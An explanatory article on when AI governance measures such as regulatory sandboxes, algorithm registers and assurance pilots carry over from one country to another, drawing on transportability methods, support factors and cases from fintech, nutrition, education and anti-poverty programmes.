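# When an AI governance measure that worked in one country will work in another

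## Sandboxes, registers and assurance pilots, and what it means to copy one

AI governance is the laws, institutions and working practices through which governments and companies control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is too new to have a long record showing which parts work, so governments try measures on a small scale. For example, a regulator might let a few firms test products under its supervision, a city might publish a list of the algorithms it uses, or an agency might pair companies with outside testers. Other governments then copy these measures, often before anyone has evaluated the results.

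Political scientists call this borrowing "policy transfer", meaning one country's use of policies, institutions or ideas from another. The source country is where the measure was first tried and its result observed. The host country copies the measure or is considering it. A host government must decide how far a report from abroad applies at home.

### The measures

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme, run by a regulator, in which firms or public bodies test a new product under supervision for a limited time, sometimes with relief from the ordinary rules. Applicants submit a product and a plan for testing it. Those accepted get advice and sometimes a licence, and the regulator learns how its rules fit the new product.

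*Regulatory sandbox* (2015) made the idea popular. It was published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, and it proposed a "safe space" where firms could try out products on real customers. In one example, a firm would offer automated financial advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each recommendation before any transaction went through. A firm without a licence could get a restricted one that covered only the test. A licensed firm could get guidance on how the rules applied to it, a waiver of a particular rule, or a letter promising that the FCA would take no enforcement action over the test.

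An algorithm register is a public web page listing the algorithms and AI systems that government bodies use. A city or ministry runs it, and departments write the entries, which typically cover what each system does and what data it uses. The process involves no testing, and no private firm has to take part. A register's benefits depend on officials filling it in and on residents, journalists or auditors reading it.

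AI assurance means testing, auditing, certifying or impact-assessing an AI system to show others that it meets stated requirements. A government agency, standards body or private scheme sets the terms, and the company that built or uses the system submits it to a tester or auditor, who produces a report or certificate that a buyer or regulator can rely on. Singapore ran a large assurance pilot in which 17 organisations using AI, from nine countries, worked with 16 specialist testers from the US, the UK and Europe, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. One chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when tested in Mandarin.

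A measure's name is a poor guide to what kind of measure it is. In July 2025 Singapore followed its assurance pilot with a "Global AI Assurance Sandbox", in which outside testers check generative AI applications for problems such as false statements and data leaks. It is an assurance scheme by the definitions above, so a government that copied it expecting a British-style sandbox would get the wrong measure.

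### How sandboxes spread

Of these measures, sandboxes have spread furthest and are the best documented. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced plans for its sandbox in November 2015 and took the first applications in 2016. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had started a programme for consumer-friendly innovations in 2012, but the British scheme gave the idea its name and made it popular. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology ("fintech") in 57 countries. Emerging and developing economies had started 52 of them, and more than half of the 73 dated from 2018 and 2019.

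Sandboxes spread faster than the evidence about them. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, was the first evaluation of whether a sandbox helps firms raise money, and it reported that over fifty countries had already introduced one.

Regulators outside finance also took up the idea, for self-driving vehicles and even for the practice of law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 then obliged every member state to set up or join at least one AI regulatory sandbox (Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, written for the European Parliament's research service). EU legislators have since moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, under an amendment described in the Council of the EU's June 2026 statement *Artificial Intelligence*. A member state that opens a sandbox under the Act is meeting a legal duty, so its decision is little evidence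 of whether it found the British or any other experience persuasive.

The most recent world count is in *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), by the Datasphere Initiative, a data policy think tank. It found 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries as of July 2026, out of 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries. The US has 17 of the 90 and the UK has 11.

The Datasphere Initiative's earlier report, *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), counted 31 national sandboxes specifically for AI as of January 2025. Much of the increase to 90 eighteen months later comes from counting more kinds of scheme. By the 2026 report's launch dates, 69 of the 90 already existed at the end of 2024. The newer list adds local and multi-country schemes, general sandboxes where AI is one technology among several (such as Japan's), and testing platforms that do not call themselves sandboxes. It also includes 23 "operational"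 sandboxes, which offer data, software or computing power and need not involve a regulator. Excluding those leaves 67 that fit the definition used here, of which 49 are purely regulatory and 18 combine a regulator's supervision with technical facilities.

The definition matters even more inside the EU, where the Datasphere map shows AI sandboxes in 14 member states. Marcelin cites the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, who found in August 2025 that only Spain had one operating as the AI Act requires. The two counts are about a year apart, and the larger one includes schemes unrelated to the Act.

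### "It worked there", "it can be adopted here", "it will work here"

According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), supporters of AI sandboxes cite the FCA's fintech sandbox as evidence that the model works. People often argue this way about policies from other countries, but the argument combines claims that each need their own evidence. The FCA sandbox is a good case for examining those claims separately because researchers have studied it more closely than most.

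"It worked there" is a claim about what happened in the source country. To support it, a study needs internal validity, which means that it correctly shows that the measure caused the effect there. The FCA chooses which firms to admit to its sandbox, and promising firms would probably have raised more money anyway, so their success is weak evidence that the sandbox helped. Cornelli and colleagues addressed this problem by using the sandbox's staggered introduction, and estimated that firms raised 15% more capital after entering. If they are right, the British sandbox caused British fintech firms to raise more money.

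Whether a country can adopt a measure depends on its own law, budget and institutions. Germany's financial supervisors considered a sandbox and decided against it. According to World Bank staff, promoting competition is not a main part of the supervisors' legal mandate, and the supervisors thought that a strict reading of it could not justify a scheme meant to boost competition. They also worried that admitting particular firms would create conflicts of interest, and much of the relevant law came from the EU, so they could not relax it. They set up only a contact point for questions from innovative firms. The FCA, by contrast, has promoting effective competition as one of its statutory objectives. A different estimate from the British funding data would not have changed the German supervisors' mandate.

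Money can also be an obstacle. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, cites a 2019 survey in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would take. A country could also copy a sandbox's rules exactly and still lack the conditions that made it succeed. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, discusses the AI sandbox of Norway's data protection authority, which grants no exemptions from the law or from fines and consists mostly of dialogue and non-binding advice. She attributes its success to the authority's strong position, its openness and the mutual recognition between it and the firms.

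A measure can fail in a new country even where it is easy to adopt. Dozens of countries passed the necessary rules and opened a fintech sandbox. The World Bank reports that in some of them, no firm came forward that was ready to test, and the regulators had to close the scheme. This was usually because the local market had few or no young fintech companies. The British result is an average gain per participating firm, so it doesn't apply where no firm participates.

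External validity is the question of whether an effect found in one place, time and form also holds in another. A very good study in the source country does not answer it. Cartwright (2007), a philosopher of science, argues that even randomised trials, which assign people to a treatment by chance and are the strongest common design for internal validity, give results that are formally valid only for the group enrolled. The common advice is to expect the same result wherever the new population is "sufficiently similar" to the old one. *I've been reading*, a World Bank blog post about a later book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, notes that they criticise this advice, and the German case suggests one reason to. Britain and Germany are both rich countries with large financial sectors, and both were under EU financial law in the sandbox's early years, so anyone scoring them for similarity would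 have put them close together. But the deciding factor was the wording of a supervisor's mandate, which few people would have thought to compare.

Regulators encountered the same sort of difference when they tried to run a sandbox jointly. From 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test one product in several countries at once, if they met each country's entry criteria. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run another round.

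A discouraging case abroad is not conclusive either. Sierra Leone had a small financial sector and hardly any fintech firms, conditions in which World Bank staff advise against a sandbox. Its central bank and partners first held a competition that offered winners prize money and a guaranteed place in the sandbox. Twenty innovators applied, and four firms made up the first group in May 2018. Some better-placed regulators had less uptake, though these figures don't measure what the testing achieved.

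### Worked at what?

So far, "worked" has meant that firms raised more money, because that is what the best study measured. A government might instead want a sandbox to produce clearer rules, less harm to the public or more public trust. The FCA listed four expected benefits in 2015. Allen, a critic of sandboxes, observes that three of them, faster launches, easier finance and more products on trial, mainly serve the innovators. Only the fourth, building consumer safeguards into new products, directly addresses the public's needs.

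There is some evidence that sandboxes lead to clearer rules, though nearly all of it is self-reported by regulators. In a survey that the World Bank helped to run, about half of the authorities said that live testing had led them to change a regulation. But some of the policymakers interviewed credited open discussion with firms, which does not require a sandbox. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to around 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75% of the applications it received were later withdrawn or went ahead without the sandbox. If discussion with firms is what makes rules clearer, a host country could get the same benefit for much less money without a sandbox.

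Evidence on harm is thinner. The World Bank's staff found no recorded consumer complaint against a sandbox firm in any country as of 2020, but tests with few customers over a few months would not produce many complaints. Allen also cites Doug Sarro's research on how Canadian securities regulators handled crypto trading platforms in their sandboxes. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had turned into serious and public harm.

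The OECD's article has public trust in its title, but its examples of what a good evaluation of AI sandboxes would track include neither trust nor harm, only faster time to market, clearer rules and updated laws.

A measure may have succeeded in the source country on an outcome that the host country does not much care about. A finance ministry that wants its start-ups to attract investors can learn something from the British study, but a data protection authority that wants fewer harmful systems in use can learn very little from it, however good the study is.

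A host usually has less evidence than this for AI measures, because most pilots report activity rather than effects. Activity is what the scheme did, such as how many firms it admitted, systems it tested or entries it published. An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the scheme, and measuring it requires some kind of comparison. The World Bank's staff warn against treating the number of firms admitted as a measure of achievement, but that is often the figure pilots report.

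The 2019 evaluation of South Korea's financial sandbox went further than counting admissions. It reported that 23 firms had added 225 jobs and that 11 firms had attracted 120 billion won of investment. These outcomes are worth knowing, but they don't show that the sandbox caused them, because young firms in a growing industry hire people and raise money anyway, and the figures come with no estimate of what these firms would have done outside the sandbox.

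Singapore's assurance pilot has a similar gap. The testing exposed a real fault, the Mandarin leak, which was presumably fixed. But the OECD's account does not compare companies that go through such testing with companies that do not, so it does not show whether the tested companies release safer systems.

Activity reports are useful for one question, whether another country could adopt the measure. Spain's AI sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, meaning systems in the AI Act's most heavily regulated permitted category, and by December the Spanish supervisor had published guidelines drawing on the experience. For another EU member state applying the same Act, that is decent evidence that a national authority can open a sandbox, find companies willing to bring in high-risk systems, and publish guidance for other companies.

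## Calculating what an effect measured in one country implies for another

A host government may have a credible estimate of a measure's effect, and not just a report of activity. For example, Cornelli and colleagues estimate that firms that entered the British sandbox raised 15% more capital. The government shouldn't expect the same 15% at home, but it can measure some of the differences between the two countries, such as the share of firms that are young, and adjust the estimate for them with simple arithmetic.

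Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out the formal conditions under which an effect measured in one population can be calculated for another without repeating the experiment there. They call this problem transportability. They complain that researchers usually list "threats" to generalising a result and seldom state the assumptions that would justify it. This is partly, they suggest, because warning of threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

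### The transport formula

Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the Los Angeles average is wrong for New York. But the trial also shows the effect at each age, and anyone can look up how old New Yorkers are. So the analyst takes the effect at each age from Los Angeles, weights it by the share of New Yorkers of that age, and adds up the results:

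P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

- x is the measure, such as entry to a sandbox, and y is an outcome, such as raising a certain amount of money.
- z is a trait that changes the effect, such as age.
- P is a probability in the source and P* a probability in the host. The upright bar means "given".
- do(x) means that someone applies the measure to the cases, as in an experiment. Merely observing cases that chose it for themselves is different, because they may be unusual.
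- P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of outcome y in the source, among cases with trait z, when the measure is applied to them.
- P*(z) is the share of cases in the host that have trait z, and Σ_z means "add up over every value of z".

The left-hand side is the chance of outcome y in the host if the host applied the measure. The effect is that chance minus the chance without the measure, calculated the same way. Both chances are averages with the same weights, so an analyst can also apply the weights directly to the effects.

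The host supplies only P*(z), a headcount, so it needs no trial of its own. The source has to supply a true causal effect for each kind of case, which means that any mistake in the source study carries over to the host. The calculation is valid under three conditions:

- Researchers have measured every trait that both changes the effect and differs between the two countries.
- The host has no kind of case that was absent from the source.
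- The effect within each kind of case is the same in both countries.

A trait matters only if it changes the size of the effect and its distribution differs between the two populations. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) uses the example of an experiment on whether generative AI helps code reviewers find more defects. If novices gain more from the AI than experts do, a company with few novices should expect a smaller gain than it would see in an experiment made up mostly of novices, such as students. If novices and experts gain equally, or if the company has the same mix as the experiment, the company can ignore differences in experience.

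The hardest condition to defend is that the measure has the same effect in both countries within each kind of case, because nobody has run it in the host country. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this condition can fail even when the original trial was well run, if an unmeasured trait changes the effect and is distributed differently in the two populations.

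### A worked example, with invented numbers

Imagine a sandbox that raises funding by 20% for young firms and by 5% for older ones. In the source country two thirds of the firms are young. The average gain is

2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 5% = 15%

In the host only one fifth of the firms are young, so the formula gives

1/5 × 20% + 4/5 × 5% = 8%

The 15% was chosen to match the British estimate, but the split by age is made up. The host country should expect about half the source country's gain, even though each firm responds the same way as its counterpart abroad. Because the 8% is an average over firms, the total amount raised will grow by less than 8% if older firms raise much larger sums than young ones.

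Now suppose the host also has a kind of firm that the source's sandbox never admitted, such as state-owned firms. These make up 30% of its firms, while young private firms make up 20% and older private firms 50%. The private firms contribute 6.5 percentage points to the average gain (0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 5), but the source provides no estimate for the state-owned firms. If their gain could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, the host's average lies between 6.5% and 12.5%. More data like Britain's would not narrow this range, because they would include no state-owned firms.

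The more serious failure happens without warning. Suppose the sandbox works in the source because investors treat the regulator's acceptance of a firm as a sign that the firm is sound, but investors in the host where the formula gave 8% pay no attention to the regulator. The true effect in that host is zero for young and old firms alike, but the formula still gives 8%, because it uses only the effects from the source and the ages of the host's firms. Recording more traits of each firm wouldn't help. Every firm in the source dealt with the same investors, so the source's data can't be used to estimate how much the effect depended on them. Investors' trust in the regulator is a support factor, a local condition that must be present for a measure to produce its effect.

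Adjusting for the wrong trait also causes errors. Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that the Los Angeles trial recorded people's language skills, which go with age but don't affect the outcome, that it didn't record age, and that New Yorkers have different skills. The Los Angeles average applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same ages and simply learn the language younger, but it needs correcting if the skills differ because the ages do. The data on skills look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know how the difference arose. A sandbox study that recorded staff numbers instead of age would have the same problem, because young firms that hired quickly in the host country would look older than they are.

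A trait that the measure changes is also unsuitable, at least in this formula. Sandboxes sometimes grant licences, for example, so an analyst shouldn't group firms by whether they hold one. For such traits, under further assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim derive a different formula that weights by each value's share among those in the host country who receive the treatment.

Their general method is to draw a diagram of what causes what, mark every point where the two populations might differ, and apply a set of algebraic rules to find out whether there is a valid formula for the effect in the second country. If an analyst marks every point in the diagram, the result from the first country can't be used. They admit that this method requires more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram of one place.

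### Four ways in which settings differ

The political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman divide external validity into four dimensions: people, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Singapore's assurance pilot can illustrate them. Its effect was not measured, but we can suppose that it was, and that another government wants to know what it would gain by copying the pilot.

The "people" here are organisations and their AI systems. Organisations willing to show their systems to outsiders may be more careful than most, and a host that made testing compulsory would also reach the careless ones. If the pilot had included enough of both, the host could use the transport formula to reweight the pilot's results.

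The treatment was testing by outside specialists. A host country that used its own officials, or accepted companies' reports on themselves, would be applying a different measure under the same name, and reweighting organisations can't correct for that. The host could copy the procedure closely, or try several versions and see whether the difference matters.

The outcome a pilot measures may also differ from the one that matters to a host country. Testers in the pilot could observe faults, such as the chatbot's leak in Mandarin, but a host may care about how many people an AI system harms over the following year. That depends on whether companies fix what testers find, which a count of faults doesn't measure.

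Contexts are features of the place, such as liability law or the market for testers, and of the time, such as the general state of AI when the pilot ran, which matters because an effect can change over the years. Whether a feature counts as one of people or of context depends on the source's data. For example, the Singapore testers tried the chatbot in English and Mandarin, so a host with more Mandarin speakers could reweight the results by language. A host whose residents speak Vietnamese has no Vietnamese results to reweight, so it has to argue from how such chatbots work.

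### When the difference lies between whole countries

Context is hard to account for because each country provides only one observation of its own law, market or regulator. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) illustrates this problem with seven randomised experiments on microcredit (small loans, typically to poor households), each in a different country. The paper sets aside one country's result and tries to predict it from the other six.

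The countries' programmes differed in interest rates, loan sizes relative to income and how lenders promoted the loans. The model also allowed for curved relationships and interactions between these features, which gave it nine country-level terms. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the terms' coefficients cannot be estimated. Enrolling more households in each country makes each country's result more precise but adds no comparisons. Anyone who relies on the British sandbox study alone has one source country, and so no comparison between countries.

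Boyarsky and colleagues therefore calculated a range and narrowed it by adding assumptions one at a time. They assumed first that no single term shifts household revenue by more than a set amount, then that more expensive credit doesn't increase the benefit of having access to it, and finally that combinations of traits matter no more than any trait does by itself. For Bosnia, these assumptions gave an effect between 37 and 127 units of revenue, and the experiment there had found 80. For Morocco, they gave a range from −1,653 to 4,763, although the experiment there had found 81. Morocco's programme was much further than Bosnia's from the range of conditions that the other six countries had tried.

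Even the Bosnian prediction is fragile. It depends on the strictest form of the last assumption and on all six source countries. If any one country is left out, the range includes zero. The range also includes zero after allowing for chance in the original samples.

### Direction and size

It is easier to predict whether a measure will help or harm than to predict the size of its effect. In the invented example, the average gain lies between 5% and 20% whatever the mix of young and older firms, so a host that knows nothing about its firms' ages can still expect a gain, provided the effect within each kind of firm carries over. The host could still see a gain if those effects were somewhat different. If its investors took half as much notice of the regulator and both gains halved, the average would drop from 8% to 4%.

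If a measure's effect has the same direction in several countries chosen to be different, that is good evidence that it will have that direction in another country, at least when that country's conditions fall within the range the others cover.

Knowing the direction of an effect is often enough to test a theory or rule out a harmful measure, but setting a budget also requires knowing its size. Suppose a sandbox is worth its cost only if it raises firms' funding by at least 10%. It would be a good investment in the invented source country, where it raises funding by 15%, but a poor one in the host, where it raises funding by 8%.

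### How far effects vary in practice

How much this matters depends on how much effects really vary between places. There are too few evaluations of AI measures to estimate that variation, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

The economist Eva Vivalt collected evaluations of international development programmes. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, the collection covers 635 papers with 15,024 estimates of effects, on 20 types of programme. With many results for the same type of programme, a researcher can test how well some predict others. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) found that effects varied a great deal, though allowing for characteristics of the studies reduced the variation appreciably. In particular, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental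 organisations, even after allowing for sample size. A government that copies a small, expertly run AI pilot and hands it to an ordinary ministry should probably expect a smaller effect than the pilot had.

In an online discussion, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, Vivalt reported that geography had little or no bearing on the effects in the data. Vivalt thought people put too much weight on having an evaluation from their own location and too little on the details of implementation. This is a reason to doubt that a neighbouring country's result is automatically the best guide to how an AI measure will work.

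Development programmes of the same type can still differ a lot. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyses a cleaner case, 111 randomised trials of one nearly identical programme. The company Opower sent American households letters on behalf of their electricity suppliers that compared each household's consumption with its neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. The trials covered 8.6 million households and 58 suppliers.

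Allcott tested how well the first ten trials predicted the results of the other 101. The first ten covered about 508,000 households around the country and had detailed data on incomes, houses and past consumption. They reduced electricity use by about 1.7% on average, while the later trials reduced it by 1.26%. Adjusting for household traits, as the transport formula does, did not improve the prediction. One method of adjustment left it at about 1.7%, and the other raised it to about 1.9%, mainly because more households at the later sites had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings in the early data. On a national scale, the adjusted predictions would have overstated the first year's savings by $560–920 million.

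The early sites were unrepresentative. Opower's founders talked to between 50 and 100 suppliers to sign up the first ten. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were keener to join, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many suppliers began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, before moving on to others. For-profit suppliers mostly waited for proof that the programme worked, and their customers saved less. Allcott calls this site selection bias, where the places that try a measure first differ from later ones in ways that affect how well it works. The supplier traits that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites.

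Energy savings at the 111 sites ranged from 0.5% to 2.6%, so the early trials reliably indicated that later sites would save energy but were a poor guide to how much. The bias shrank slowly as the number of sites grew, and the average of the sites so far did not come close to the accuracy of a random sample until at least 80 had joined.

Statistical adjustment has also disappointed in social science experiments. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments as exactly as they could. It used each site's result to predict the result at another, adjusting for participants' traits such as age, education, income and political views. Ranges that should have contained the actual result 95% of the time did so less often, and adjusted ranges sometimes did worse than unadjusted ones. The paper also found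 that, on a common scale, the measured differences between two sites were usually at least as large as the unmeasured ones. The size of the measured differences can therefore indicate how wide a margin of error to allow. The paper limits this finding to settings where everyone tries to follow the same procedure, but governments that copy a sandbox often change it.

Some government regulators closely resemble Allcott's suppliers, such as the FCA, which has a competition mandate and oversees a large financial sector, and Norway's data protection authority, which has a strong position. Pioneers like these probably get better results than the countries that follow them. The bias can also run the other way, because an innovative organisation may, as Allcott notes, already run many effective programmes and gain little from one more.

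Choosing the places to evaluate at random removes this bias, and in Allcott's data even a fairly small random sample gave noticeably better predictions. Governments don't adopt AI measures at random, but a legal duty to adopt one has some of the same benefit. The AI Act's sandbox requirement covers every EU member state, including those that would never have volunteered. If researchers measure the effects in all of them, the average should predict the effect in a late, reluctant adopter better than the results from an early adopter such as Spain.

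## Local conditions that a measure needs in order to work

Adjusting a result for measured traits, as the transport formula does, cannot help when the effect depends on something the source study never recorded. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie instead ask what else must be in place for a measure to have any effect, and then whether those things exist in the new country.

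### What a support factor is

In *Evidence alone is not enough* (2012), Hardie gives the example of security cameras. Cameras that reduce crime by deterring thieves need police close enough to make an arrest likely, and those that reduce it by helping to convict thieves also need courts that accept the footage. In each case the camera reduces crime only in combination with other causes, which are its support factors.

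The claim "cameras reduce crime" is incomplete because it leaves out the police and the courts. The conditions to check also depend on how the measure works. A regulatory sandbox may work because investors trust the regulator, in which case it needs investors with that trust, or because the regulator's advice saves firms months of legal work, in which case it needs staff who know the rules well. An estimate that firms in the sandbox raise 15% more money doesn't show which explanation is right.

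The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a measure produces a gain *b* for everyone who has all the support factors and nothing for anyone else, and that a share *s* of the population has them. Then

average effect = s × b

A hypothetical regulatory sandbox raises funding by 20% for firms whose investors trust the regulator and has no effect on other firms. If three quarters of firms in the source country have such investors, the average gain there is 15%. If only a tenth of firms in the host country do, the average gain there is 2%.

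A randomised trial in the source country would correctly find 15%, and the researchers could complete it without noticing that trust matters.

Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) gives two further conditions for a result from one place to be evidence about another. The measure must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and at least some people in the new place must have a complete set of support factors. Meeting both conditions shows only that the measure will work for somebody there. Predicting the average effect also requires an estimate of *s*.

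To find the support factors, Hardie suggests working out how the original success came about. A large randomised trial in Tennessee showed that young pupils learn more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the state and ran short of qualified teachers and classrooms. The Tennessee trial had needed both too, but it was small enough that supply was not a concern.

### A nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

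In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a project in which community health workers weighed young children, gave extra food to the malnourished and taught mothers to make better use of the food they had. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994) credited the project with most of an unprecedented fall in malnutrition in the areas it covered.

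Malnutrition was worse in Bangladesh, where about 64% of children under five were stunted (much too short for their age) in the early 1990s. The World Bank proposed a project modelled on Tamil Nadu's and won over a reluctant government, partly by cutting the plan from 70 sub-districts to 40. The project began in 1995 with a budget of $67 million. More than half of the money for its activities went to weighing children, counselling mothers, and feeding malnourished children under two and pregnant women.

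Many people took part, and the project's own monitoring showed large falls in severe malnutrition. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) found that comparison with areas outside the project was much less favorable. Pregnant women in the project gained as much weight as planned, but so did women elsewhere. The extra food did help children, especially the most malnourished. The evaluators rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory". By then, Bangladesh had already begun to extend the project nationwide.

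Cartwright and Hardie's explanation is that mothers in Bangladesh did not control the family's food. In many rural households men did the shopping, and a wife who lived with her husband's parents often had to defer to her mother-in-law. Teaching a mother how to feed her child changes little if someone else decides what the child eats. On this account, mothers' control over food was a support factor that Tamil Nadu had and Bangladesh lacked.

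Other researchers stress different conditions. The World Bank's evaluators found that the project often fed the wrong women, that families shared out the extra food or used it to replace ordinary meals, and that mothers learned the advice but often did not follow it. White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, attribute mothers' failure to follow the advice to a lack of resources, including time. These explanations overlap, since a mother with little say over food would also find it hard to stop others from eating her child's share. But they call for different remedies, such as inviting the mother-in-law, choosing recipients better or giving the family money.

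A later trial in Bangladesh combined two of these repairs. Families received cash and nutrition training, and the organisers invited husbands and mothers-in-law to some of the sessions. Children's height for their age rose by 0.25 standard deviations, a large effect, according to the Communication Initiative, a health communication network. (A standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies.) This fits Cartwright and Hardie's account, but the result is for the whole package, so we cannot tell how much the relatives' attendance contributed.

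### Contract teachers in Kenya

Support factors can differ within one country, depending on who runs the measure. Kenya had too few primary teachers, and those in the civil service earned about $261 a month and had secure jobs. Hiring trained teachers on short contracts was cheaper, and schools could decline to renew a contract if the teaching was poor. Trials of such contracts raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations in western Kenya, where a non-governmental organisation (NGO) ran the scheme, and by about 0.15 in India.

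In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the government could get the same result. They randomly divided 192 state schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher. The other two did, with the charity World Vision running the scheme in one group and the education ministry running it in the other. Both used the same contracts and timetable, and both offered most teachers $67 a month and the rest $121.

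After 17 months, pupils in World Vision's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those in schools without an extra teacher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the ministry's schools, the gain was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

The gap depends on a statistical adjustment for the ministry's schools having started, by chance, with slightly better scores. Without it, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, a negligible difference. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for preferring the adjusted figures, and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random assignment. But because the gap depends on this adjustment, the study is weaker evidence against the ministry's scheme than people usually take it to be.

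The most likely explanation for the gap is that the ministry's teachers, despite their temporary contracts, expected permanent jobs regardless of performance and so had less reason to work hard. While the trial was running, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and called a national strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The teachers in the trial were not part of that deal, but 38% of those under the ministry felt that the union represented them, compared with 15% of those under World Vision.

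The ministry also paid its teachers an average of three months late, compared with two months at World Vision. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for about half of the gap. This estimate is based on correlations, because teachers' contact with union officials was not randomized.

The ministry's scheme did very well, with a gain of 0.53, where the ministry chose the teachers centrally, paid the higher salary and trained school committees to supervise them. This suggests the ministry could succeed, but only four schools had that combination, so the figure is uncertain. The national programme left out the committee training.

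The two groups of schools in Bold and colleagues' experiment were in the same country at the same time, and their pupils differed only by chance, so adjusting for pupils' traits could not have predicted the ministry's result from World Vision's. Similarly, a government that copies another's audit scheme word for word may find that companies do not expect its regulator to act on a bad audit.

### An anti-poverty programme in six countries

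BRAC, a large Bangladeshi NGO, designed a "graduation" programme to move very poor households into self-employment. Each household gets an asset, usually livestock, and training in how to use it. The household also gets food or cash for some months, so that it does not have to eat or sell the animals. Staff visit regularly for about two years, and most versions add a savings account and health education.

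*A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised trials of the programme with 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. When the programme ended, consumption per person was about 5% higher in households that had received it than in the control group, and the gain was just as large a year later. The researchers report that consumption was significantly higher in every country except Honduras, though some of the gains in Peru were weak.

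The table shows the programme's cost and its ratio of benefits to costs. A ratio above 1 means that the benefits were larger. The calculation assumes that the gain in the third year lasts for ever, so the result depends heavily on the discount rate. A higher rate gives the distant future less weight.

| Country | Most common asset | Cost per household (international dollars) | Benefits ÷ costs, 5% discount rate | Benefits ÷ costs, 10% discount rate |
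|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Goats | 1,455 | 4.33 | 2.11 |
| Ethiopia | Sheep and goats | 4,157 | 2.60 | 1.24 |
| Pakistan | Goats | 5,962 | 1.79 | 0.88 |
| Peru | Guinea pigs | 5,742 | 1.46 | 0.69 |
| Ghana | Goats and hens | 5,408 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| Honduras | Chickens | 3,090 | −1.98 | −0.84 |

In Honduras, 83% of households in a programme that gave people livestock chose chickens, and many of the birds died of disease. By the third year most families had lost their main asset and were consuming no more than the control group. Healthy animals are an obvious support factor for such a programme, though Banerjee and colleagues warn that explaining a result after the fact is risky.

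This transfer went better than Bangladesh's nutrition project for at least two plausible reasons. First, the organisers kept the principles fixed and adapted the details. They studied local markets before choosing which assets to offer, and in Ethiopia, where the government prohibited unconditional gifts to the poor, they required households to save an amount equal to the asset's value. Second, they visited the programmes in Bangladesh and India to see how the work was done.

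The other reason is that the programme supplied many of its own support factors. Families who received a goat, for example, also received food so that they would not have to eat the animal. Sierra Leone's central bank did something similar for its sandbox by holding a competition to find innovators in a country with hardly any fintech firms. Supplying the missing conditions is expensive, though. The graduation programme cost between 62% and 145% of what a household consumed in a year, and the trials did not test which parts were necessary.

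Banerjee and colleagues expected governments could get similar results if they ran the programme in a similar way on a larger scale. Kenya's experience with contract teachers shows that this condition is hard to meet.

### Weak local evidence or strong foreign evidence

The economists Pritchett and Sandefur (2015) argue in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* that a poor local study is often a better guide for a host government than a rigorous trial from abroad.

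Differences between those who join a programme and those who don't bias a crude local comparison, and a foreign trial's effect may differ from the effect at home. Suppose a sandbox's true effect in the host country is 8%, a foreign trial finds 15%, and a crude local comparison finds 12% because the better firms got in. The local estimate is wrong by 4 points and the foreign one by 7. Pritchett and Sandefur compared errors like these for microcredit, migration and education programmes, using the mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging and so penalises large ones. Local evidence without an experiment had a lower mean squared error than experiments from elsewhere.

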